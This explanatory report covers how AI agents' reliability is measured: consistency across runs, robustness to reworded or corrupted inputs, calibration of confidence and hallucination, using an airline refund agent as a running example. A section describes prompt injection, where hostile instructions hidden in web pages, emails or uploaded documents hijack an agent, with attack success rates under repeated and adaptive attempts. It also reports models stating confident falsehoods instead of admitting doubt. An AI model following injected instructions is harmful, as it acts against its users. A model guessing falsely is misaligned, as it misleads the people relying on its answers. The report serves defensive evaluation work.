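*τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that models now routinely score above 80% on the original tasks. It describes a harder successor that gives the agent a bank's 698 internal documents, with an average task requiring information from about 19 of them. In March 2026 the best model averaged 25.5% on it and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. By May the best was GPT-5.5, with an average of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since recorded an average of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max.

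Other benchmarks have adopted the same measure. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, has results from eight runs per task:

| Model | Average success rate | All four runs succeed (pass^4) | All eight runs succeed (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 18% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |
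| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 19% | 18% |

If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be only 5%. Its actual pass^8 is 44%, which means it solves many of the tasks nearly every time and struggles with the others. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of tasks on all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed almost none. A company could look for what those 18% of tasks have in common and give Gemini 3.8 Flash only that kind of work.

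A deployer would need more than eight successful runs before relying on an agent, because an agent that fails a task 31% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing it eight times in a row.

With 20 runs per task, Li and colleagues found similar gaps. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 runs. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% every time. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Among the models that the team had not trained further, GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success but second by pass^20, the share of tasks completed in all 20 runs.

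### Scoring the consistency of outcomes

pass^k falls when an agent becomes less capable as well as when it becomes less consistent. To isolate consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take each task's success rate p and calculate

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If outcome consistency is C, two runs of the same task have the same outcome with probability (1 + C)/2, averaged over tasks.

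Consider two agents that each succeed 60% of the time:

| | Always solves the same 60% of tasks | Solves every task 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.078 |
| True outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average consistency score from five runs | 1 | 0.23 |

The last row shows a flaw in short tests. An agent with a 60% chance of success will sometimes pass a task five times out of five, and that task then scores a perfect 1. With K runs per task, the average score is

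C + (1 − C)/K

For the second agent, this is 0.04 + 0.96/5, or 0.23. A tester can correct the measured score by multiplying it by K, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by K − 1. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs without this correction, so their outcome consistency scores, which were low for all 15 models, are if anything too high.

Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which formula the testers used. Rabanser and colleagues thank several readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation in an earlier preprint. The published paper's formula also differs from the one in Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, a web page describing the team's measures. The web page's formula gives a task a score of 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if any run differs, so four successes in five runs count as no more consistent than three.

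### Comparing steps and costs

An agent can reach the same result through different steps. A coding agent asked to check what a login form accepts might start with the part users see, the part on the server, or the tests. Rabanser and colleagues note that this variation makes the agent's work harder to audit, even when the final code is correct.

Their first measure compares the mix of actions in two runs. The tester works out what share of each run went on each type of action, giving two distributions P and Q, and takes their average, M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

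JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all the types of action. The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Suppose one run looks up a booking and reads the fare rules, while another looks up the booking and searches old emails. Half of each run matches, and the divergence is 0.5. Consistency is 1 minus the divergence, averaged over all pairs of runs. Princeton HAL takes the square root of the divergence first, which makes small differences count for more.

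The order of actions needs a separate measure. Rabanser and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. They divide it by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the result from 1. Suppose one run looks up the booking, reads the fare rules and pays the refund, and another reads the rules before looking up the booking. The mix of actions is identical, but turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is only 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The formula doesn't distinguish harmless differences in order, like this one, from harmful ones, such as paying the refund before reading the fare rules.

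The tester measures variation in cost with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If four runs cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60 cents, the mean and standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the coefficient is 1. Rabanser and colleagues average the coefficients for money, time and other resources, and convert the average x into a score of e^(−x), so an average of 1 gives a score of 0.37. The coefficient is relative to the mean, so a swing from 1 cent to 6 cents counts the same as one from $10 to $60. The airline would therefore also want to know the cost of the most expensive run in dollars.

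### Why identical requests get different answers

Models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, when the answer should in theory be the same every time. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines.

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

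Contrary to a common explanation for the varying answers, Horace He argues that when a language model produces text, the graphics chip does not add up the results of its thousands of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish. The same multiplication of two large tables of numbers, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

The variation comes from batching. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides long sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The airline's customer may get a different answer because other people were using the same server. Usually the rounding makes no visible difference, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first,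 and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the system runs more slowly. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had not put much work into speed, so the improved version's 62% longer running time could probably be reduced.

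Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Early differences can do more damage in a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences can change such a model's line of reasoning and affect its accuracy. Changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also alter the output, so an airline that runs the model on a supplier's servers depends on the supplier to keep these fixed.

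Even a perfect fix would be of limited help to the airline, because customers hardly ever send exactly the same text, and the dates, fares and search results that an agent sees change constantly. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of runs because it interprets the fare rules one way on some runs and another way on others. With the fix, it would always give the same interpretation for the same exact wording and score a perfect 1 for outcome consistency, but a passenger who added a comma might still get the opposite answer. The fix is more useful for finding faults, because engineers can reproduce a failure exactly and check whether a repair works.

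### Useful variation and consistent errors

Users can raise the temperature when they want more variation, as in brainstorming. Variation also helps where bad results are easy to catch. If a coding agent has a 20% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, and the tests reliably catch bad fixes, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one good fix. A perfectly consistent agent that failed the first time would fail the other nine times too.

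Rabanser and colleagues add that varying its steps can help an agent get around unexpected obstacles, and that training a model for consistency may discourage it from exploring better strategies. They suggest that deployers leave out any measure that conflicts with the system's purpose. The airline might want fixed outcomes for refunds but let the agent look up information in any order.

A consistency score means little without the success rate, because a system can also score high by failing nearly every time. Li and colleagues found that Mistral Large 3 completed only 4.7% of their business tasks on average. With a success rate that low, its outcome consistency must be at least 0.82, no matter how the successes were spread across the tasks.

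Repetition is good at exposing random errors but not systematic ones. If the airline gives its agent last year's fare rules, the agent may refuse the same valid refund on all 20 runs. A majority vote across the runs would not help, because they all rely on the same outdated rules. To catch this kind of error, someone has to compare the outcome with the correct answer.

Sometimes the supposed correct answer is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite a review that found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. An agent could be marked as failing such a task on every run even if it always handled it properly. To look for problems of this kind in the shop tasks, Yao and colleagues had run GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each task and checked those with very low success rates by hand. The airline could also check by hand any request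 that its agent fails on every run before concluding that the agent is at fault.

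## Testing whether performance survives changed conditions and attacks

A consistency test keeps everything fixed, but in real use customers word the same request in different ways, the booking system sometimes fails to respond, suppliers change their data formats, and a few people try to cheat. To find out whether its agent still works under these conditions, the airline has to introduce such changes one at a time and compare the results with those on the unchanged tasks.

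### Rewording the request

Rabanser and colleagues tested how agents handle rewording by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. An agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request. Lassiter and Bent would also vary grammar, capitalization and spelling, since customers write in everything from full sentences to shorthand like "pls lmk".

A paraphrase can change the task. Suppose a customer writes "Cancel my flight if I can get a full refund", and a tester paraphrases this as "Please cancel my flight and refund me", which drops the condition. If the ticket is non-refundable, an agent that cancels the flight has mishandled the first request but arguably not the second. A tester who grades both against the same answer would blame the agent for an error in the paraphrase.

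To prevent this, the airline can list every name, date, amount and condition in the original, then check that the new version includes them all and adds nothing. An employee who hasn't seen the original can also handle the reworded request, which should produce the same booking record. Doing this for thousands of paraphrases would take too long, so staff might check a random sample and leave the rest to a second language model. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a checking model to reject any altered task that has lost its original goal, can no longer be solved or differs from the original in more than one respect. It is still worth having people check a sample, because the two models may tend to make the same mistakes.

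The airline also has to run the original and reworded requests the same number of times, and more than once each. An agent that fails one run in five will fail some reworded requests regardless of the wording, so a single run of each version can't show whether the rewording caused a failure.

### Breaking tools and changing formats

Testers can check how an agent handles tool faults by making some of its tools fail on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues set the probability of a fault at 20% and included failed logins and failed connections to other software. If the airline applied that rate to every tool call, an agent that makes ten calls per run would finish only 11% of its runs without a fault. These conditions are much harsher than normal service, but they produce plenty of faults to study.

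The right response depends on the fault. If the booking system times out once, the agent should try again. If the payment system stays down, the agent should tell the customer and pass the request to staff, and the tester should score that as a success. A harder case is a payment that goes through but is never confirmed. An agent that tries again pays the customer twice, so the tester must check that the customer was paid exactly once.

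Some faults produce no error message. A tool may return old or incomplete data that looks normal, and *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) explains that such errors often spread through the agent's later decisions. If a fare lookup returns last year's cancellation fee, the agent will calculate the wrong refund, pay it and email the customer an incorrect explanation.

Rabanser and colleagues vary data formats by renaming and rearranging fields and changing how dates appear. Lassiter and Bent imagine an agent that reads out graduates' names at a ceremony from a table in which someone has swapped the first-name and surname columns. A program can check whether a format change preserves meaning by converting the data back and comparing the result with the original. A date rewritten as "04/03/2027" fails this check if the record doesn't specify the convention, because the agent can only guess whether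 it means 4 March, as in Britain, or 3 April, as in the United States.

### The robustness ratio and what it hides

The usual score for these tests is

robustness ratio = min(accuracy under change ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% on the original tasks to 72% on the changed ones scores 0.90, the ratio of the two. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio separately for rewording, tool faults and format changes, then average the three. The average can hide a specific weakness, since an agent that scores 1 on both tool faults and format changes but 0.70 on rewording also gets 0.90.

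The cap at 1 prevents an agent from earning extra credit for doing better on the changed tasks, but it also biases the score slightly downward. Suppose rewording makes no difference to an agent with 80% accuracy, but by chance it gets 84% in one test and 76% in another. Its robustness scores are 1 and 0.95, which average 0.975 even though the agent is perfectly robust.

A more serious problem is that the ratio compares only totals. Suppose the airline rewords 100 requests and gets these results:

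| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before rewording | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before rewording | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, so the ratio is 1. But the outcome changed on 20 requests, and ten customers who would have got the right answer no longer do.

Worst-case success solves this problem by giving the agent credit for a task only if it succeeds on every version. Lassiter and Bent give the formula

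worst-case success = the average over tasks of min(s₁, s₂, …, s_M)

where M is the number of versions of a task, and each s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the table, worst-case success is 70%. An agent that handles four out of five wordings of every request has an average of 80% and a worst-case success of zero.

Worst-case success can fall but never rise as the tester adds versions, so a figure is hard to interpret without the number of versions. It also falls when an agent is inconsistent for reasons unrelated to wording. An agent that fails at random on one run in five, whatever the wording, has the same worst-case success over five versions as its pass^5 on the original wording. To separate the two effects, the airline can run the original request five times, run five paraphrases once each, and compare the results. If pass^5 is 60% and worst-case success is 45%, the changes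 in wording account for roughly 15 points.

### How much agents lose when tasks change

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 50 tasks. Half the tasks came from the APEX-Agents benchmark, which gives partial credit on tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The other half came from Toolathlon, which requires agents to complete long tasks across several software applications.

The team altered each task in 12 ways. Each time, they changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes and conversation carried over from earlier, or the descriptions of the tools. They removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or replaced something true with something false. When they removed information, the agent had to ask the user for it. For instance, in a task about a company acquisition, they deleted a figure the agent needed to calculate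 the deal's added value, but the correct answer stayed the same.

The scores below are for six of the models, followed by the average for all ten:

| Model | APEX-Agents, original → changed | Ratio | Toolathlon, original → changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 0.94 | 34.0 → 29.7 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 0.84 | 32.0 → 28.3 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 0.53 | 28.0 → 21.4 | 0.76 |
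| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 0.98 | 32.0 → 23.0 | 0.72 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 0.85 | 16.0 → 8.3 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 0.57 | 12.0 → 7.1 | 0.59 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 0.78 | 25.0 → 18.4 | 0.74 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the original APEX-Agents tasks but lost almost half of it on the changed tasks. A company that chose a model by its original score would have picked one of the most fragile. The ratio of a model's changed-task score to its original score can also mislead. Kimi-K3 lost almost nothing on APEX-Agents but still scored lower on the changed tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Hunyuan-3-High.

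The most harmful type of change depended on the tasks. For the five models with detailed results, false procedures hurt most on APEX-Agents, though several other changes were nearly as harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, so the airline would learn little about its refund agent from a robustness score on someone else's tasks.

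Subtle faults could do more harm than obvious ones. Giving Hunyuan-3-High a false description of a working tool lowered its success rate by 21 percentage points. Removing a tool lowered it by only 5 points, and adding one that didn't exist lowered it by 4. A misdescribed tool is harder to notice than a missing one because it still runs without an error. These figures are rough because each rests on about 20 altered tasks.

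Changed tasks also required more tokens. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more on average because a few became extremely long, while the median barely changed. A budget based on the median run would not account for these long runs.

The researchers then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after succeeding on the original. In 27, the model's output included no comment that anything might be wrong, and in 13 its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work. The researchers conclude that agents rarely notice faulty inputs. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they examined only failures, which exclude any run in which the agent spotted the problem and recovered.

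The team ran each version of each task only once. With 25 tasks in each half, a single task is worth up to 4 points, and Qwen3.8-Max's baseline on Toolathlon amounts to three solved tasks, so individual ratios on that benchmark could easily change if the tests were repeated. The averages are much more reliable because each compares about 250 original runs with about 3,000 changed ones.

Some of the losses may not be the agent's fault. The airline may want its agent to follow the written fare rules even when they look odd. In that case, the remedy for a false rule is to correct the documents. Rabanser and colleagues made milder changes that kept all the information intact. Most of the fifteen models they tested handled faults and new formats well, but results varied more when the wording changed.

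### Inputs unlike the training data

A model may also fail because an input differs from anything in its training data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that detects tumours in medical images. The model should still classify images correctly when they come from another hospital's scanner and differ slightly from its training images. But if an image shows a new type of tumour, the model has no basis for a correct answer and should flag the image as unfamiliar.

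Testers of image models can build both tests by keeping some scanners or tumour types out of the training data. This is harder with a language model, because outsiders seldom know what it was trained on. The airline can instead use material it knows is new, such as a fare type it launched last month. The agent should apply the rules for that fare if they are in its documents and otherwise pass the request to staff, while still handling familiar requests itself.

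Researchers at Stanford University, with funding from CSET, examined whether a model that does well on one such test also does well on others. They evaluated more than 500 image models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer and identifying land use from satellite pictures. They used five measures: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, ability to detect unfamiliar data, calibration, and resistance to images altered to fool the model.

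Many changes to the training data, model design and training procedure were also tested, but almost all improved only one measure at a time. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on slightly different data, but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar images. Methods for improving calibration generally did not improve the other measures.

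The main exception was adapting a model already trained on a large, general dataset. This raised the combined reliability score by more than 10% compared with training from scratch, but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. Models trained on both images and text did best.

CSET finds it somewhat encouraging that most fixes helped one measure without harming the rest, because developers might be able to combine them. But the finding also means that a property nobody measures, including performance in real use, may not improve at all. The study covered image classifiers, and its results may not carry over exactly to language-model agents, which already have broad initial training. The airline would still be unwise to assume that training an agent on thousands of paraphrases has made it any better at handling a payment timeout.

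### Why an attack differs from an accident

The tests so far estimate how an agent performs when conditions change without anyone intending harm, but an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Suppose one wording in 100,000 causes the agent to pay the wrong person. If ordinary customers together send 100,000 requests a year, they would use that wording about once a year. A fraudster who discovers it can use it every day and share it with others. The failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore a poor predictor of losses from fraud.

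Attackers can also retry. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

This is pass@100 from the attacker's side. To stay safe, the agent has to resist every attempt, so its own measure is pass^k.

Developers of agents worry most about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The user may have no part in the attack. The airline's agent would be exposed whenever it opens a document a customer has uploaded.

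Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan for an older model:

| Attempts | Expected success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap probably exists because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks never worked in a third of the situations, no number of retries would raise the overall rate above two thirds. But if a company's system is easy to attack, a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed against it.

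Defences also look weaker against attackers who adapt. Developers often test with a fixed set of attacks, many devised against earlier models, while a real attacker can study how the current system responds and adjust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests in which automated attackers change their approach after each answer. These tests cover users' attempts to get harmful help, not prompt injection. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed, and OpenAI considers the test especially demanding when the attacker is allowed many attempts.

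### Current rates of prompt injection

A test of prompt injection needs to measure more than the attacker's success rate, because an agent that ignored everything it read would resist every attack but be useless. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Lassiter and Bent describe, also measures how often the agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

Developers have published results from Gray Swan's tests for several models from 2026. Each figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

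| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The first two figures come from OpenAI, which used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The others come from Anthropic, as reported by The Decoder. The two companies may not have used the same attacks and settings, so comparisons within a company are more reliable than comparisons between the two. Both companies' figures show newer models resisting attacks far better than their predecessors.

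OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that used hidden instructions in the company's own automated test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a success rate of 0.21% per attack, an attacker who could keep making independent attempts would have an even chance of success after about 330. OpenAI also trained the model against GPT-Red, the automated attacker behind this test, so Gray Swan's attacks, which come from outside the company, are better evidence about unfamiliar attackers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about the earlier model's results that such percentages are not the chance of a breach in real use, which also depends on how often people attack and what else protects the system.

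A model's resistance to attack can vary widely with the job it is doing. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The airline should therefore look for results from a set-up like its own, or commission a test of its system.

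Some recent tests have found no successful attacks. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 web-browsing scenarios. By the rule of three, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. The same rule would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for similar attempts. Willison points out that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

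According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying any system where an attack could do irreversible damage. For the airline, that means limiting what the agent can pay without a person's approval, even if the agent does well in tests.

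## Predicting when the system will fail

An agent that passes tests of consistency and robustness will still get some requests wrong. If the airline can tell which ones before it pays out money, staff can handle those requests and leave the rest to the agent. A warning can come from the agent's own confidence, people's judgement about which requests are risky, or a separate program that has learned from past results.

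### Scoring an agent's confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the agent how likely its decision is to be right, after it has decided on a refund but before it pays. The airline can do this on a set of test requests and use three common scores to compare the answers with the outcomes.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The tester groups the tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps:

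ECE = the sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

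The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better:

Brier score = the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure

Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of requests. Agent A reports 70% confidence every time, while Agent B reports 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
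| ECE | 0 | 0.125 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.029 |

Agent A's confidence matches its success rate exactly, so its calibration error is zero. Agent B is 5 points too cautious on the 70% of requests it gets right and 30 points too confident on the 30% it gets wrong, so its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for Agent A and 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.3² ≈ 0.029 for Agent B.

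Agent B is much more useful to the airline despite its worse calibration. If staff take every request on which it reports less than 60% confidence, they get exactly the requests it would have got wrong. With Agent A, any threshold sends staff either every request or none.

Agent B's calibration is also easy to repair. In the tests, it was always right when it reported 95% and always wrong when it reported 30%, so the airline can read those numbers as 100% and 0%. No such adjustment can help Agent A, because it reports the same number for every request. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent's confidence predicts its failures, since any agent can achieve one by always reporting its average success rate.

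### Passing doubtful requests to a person

Most agents fall somewhere between these two. Suppose the airline gets these results from 1,000 test requests:

| Stated confidence | Requests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 6 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 |

If staff take every request below 80% confidence, they handle 100 requests and the agent makes 36 errors on the other 900. Raising the threshold to 95% cuts the agent's errors to 6, but staff then handle 400 requests, most of which the agent would have got right.

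The best threshold depends on costs. If the agent is right with probability p, a wrong decision costs L and a staff decision costs c, the airline saves money by handing over the request when (1 − p) × L is greater than c, or

p < 1 − c/L

Wrongly refusing a refund costs the airline $300 on average, so if staff time costs $3 a request, the threshold is 99%. This assumes that staff always decide correctly.

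Calibration matters for a threshold set this way. If the agent is right only 95% of the time when it reports 99%, each of those requests carries an expected loss of $15 instead of $3, and the airline would have done better to give them to staff. The airline should check the success rate near the threshold itself, because an average over all confidence levels can hide an error there.

An agent's reported confidence gives little protection when the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. An agent working from last year's fare rules may report 99% confidence in a wrong refusal, and an agent fooled by a forged document may be just as confident in a wrong approval. However confident the agent is, the airline still needs fixed rules for some requests, such as requiring staff approval for any refund to a new bank account.

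### Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

Language models often state falsehoods with confidence, an error that researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both training and grading encourage it.

Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. They compare writing true statements with the simpler job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone can use a language model for sorting, because the model gives every statement a probability, and statements above a cut-off can count as valid. For a test that mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts, they prove that

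error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration at the cut-off. The two corrections, V/E and δ, are often small. For a person's birthday, one date is valid and 364 are invalid, so V/E is 1/364. δ is small because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities.

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The share of facts that appear only once is a standard estimate of how many the text leaves out.

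Developers could use later training to teach a model to avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting doubt. On 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 10 and state about 90 falsehoods. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it lower than a passable answer containing a falsehood. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select the ones that guess.

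The proposed remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 3 points makes it worth answering only above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 points only above 90%. The airline could do the same in its own tests, by telling the agent what a wrong refund costs and checking whether it hands over more requests as the stated cost rises.

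In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The team also had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and decline if they judged their two answers inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked the safer versions lower.

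That experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but it doesn't show how much those scores influence developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy, which suggests that other considerations can outweigh leaderboard rank.

Other researchers attribute more of the problem to how people judge answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that developers often train models on human ratings, and that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess. Later training can also make a model's calibration worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding preferred answers.

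*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic view, based on a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a list of known answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible because the proof counts any response other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The airline cares whether the agent gives a wrong answer or asks for help, and the proof does not rule out asking for help.

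### How well people foresee errors

People can also predict failures, both when they decide which requests to give the agent and when they check what it produces. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied both in 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. Some were "raw" models with only pretraining, and others had further training to follow instructions or satisfy human raters.

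The researchers gave the models five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as rearranging a timetable. They worded each kind of task in 15 ways and marked every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that the model gave no real answer. People estimated how difficult the tasks were in one study and judged whether the models' answers were right in another.

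People's expectations of difficulty predicted average performance well, because all the models did worse as tasks became harder. But users could safely assume success at almost no level of difficulty. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest tasks of any kind, after allowing for lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were mostly on medium and hard tasks.

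The later models also declined to answer less often. GPT-4 almost never declined, and wrong answers replaced many of the earlier non-answers. Models did not decline much more often as tasks became harder, so a user could not take an answer to a hard question as a sign that the model could handle it.

Human checking did not make up for this, because people often accepted wrong answers, even on tasks they recognised as hard. Errors by the model and errors missed by the checker were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are hard to solve but easy to check, because anyone can compare the letters. The airline could make its agent's decisions similarly easy to check by having the agent show the fare rule and booking details behind each one.

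Larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers, and their results depended less on wording, so the title's claim that models became "less reliable" is only partly right. In the terms defined earlier, they became more capable and more robust, but their errors were no easier for users to foresee. The fall in avoidance is less worrying than it sounds, because many of the raw models' "avoidant" responses were stray text rather than refusals to answer. Still, such text was less likely to mislead users than a plausible wrong answer.

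Zhou and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Most of their participants were not experts, and the researchers didn't know how often people use each wording. They also left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, which many agents now rely on.

Those newer methods have removed some of the strangest failures. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. But models can still fail at easy tasks. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on a benchmark of simple date arithmetic. Some of its errors may have been faults in the answer key, but a 1.1% failure rate is 11 times what the airline would tolerate for major failures.

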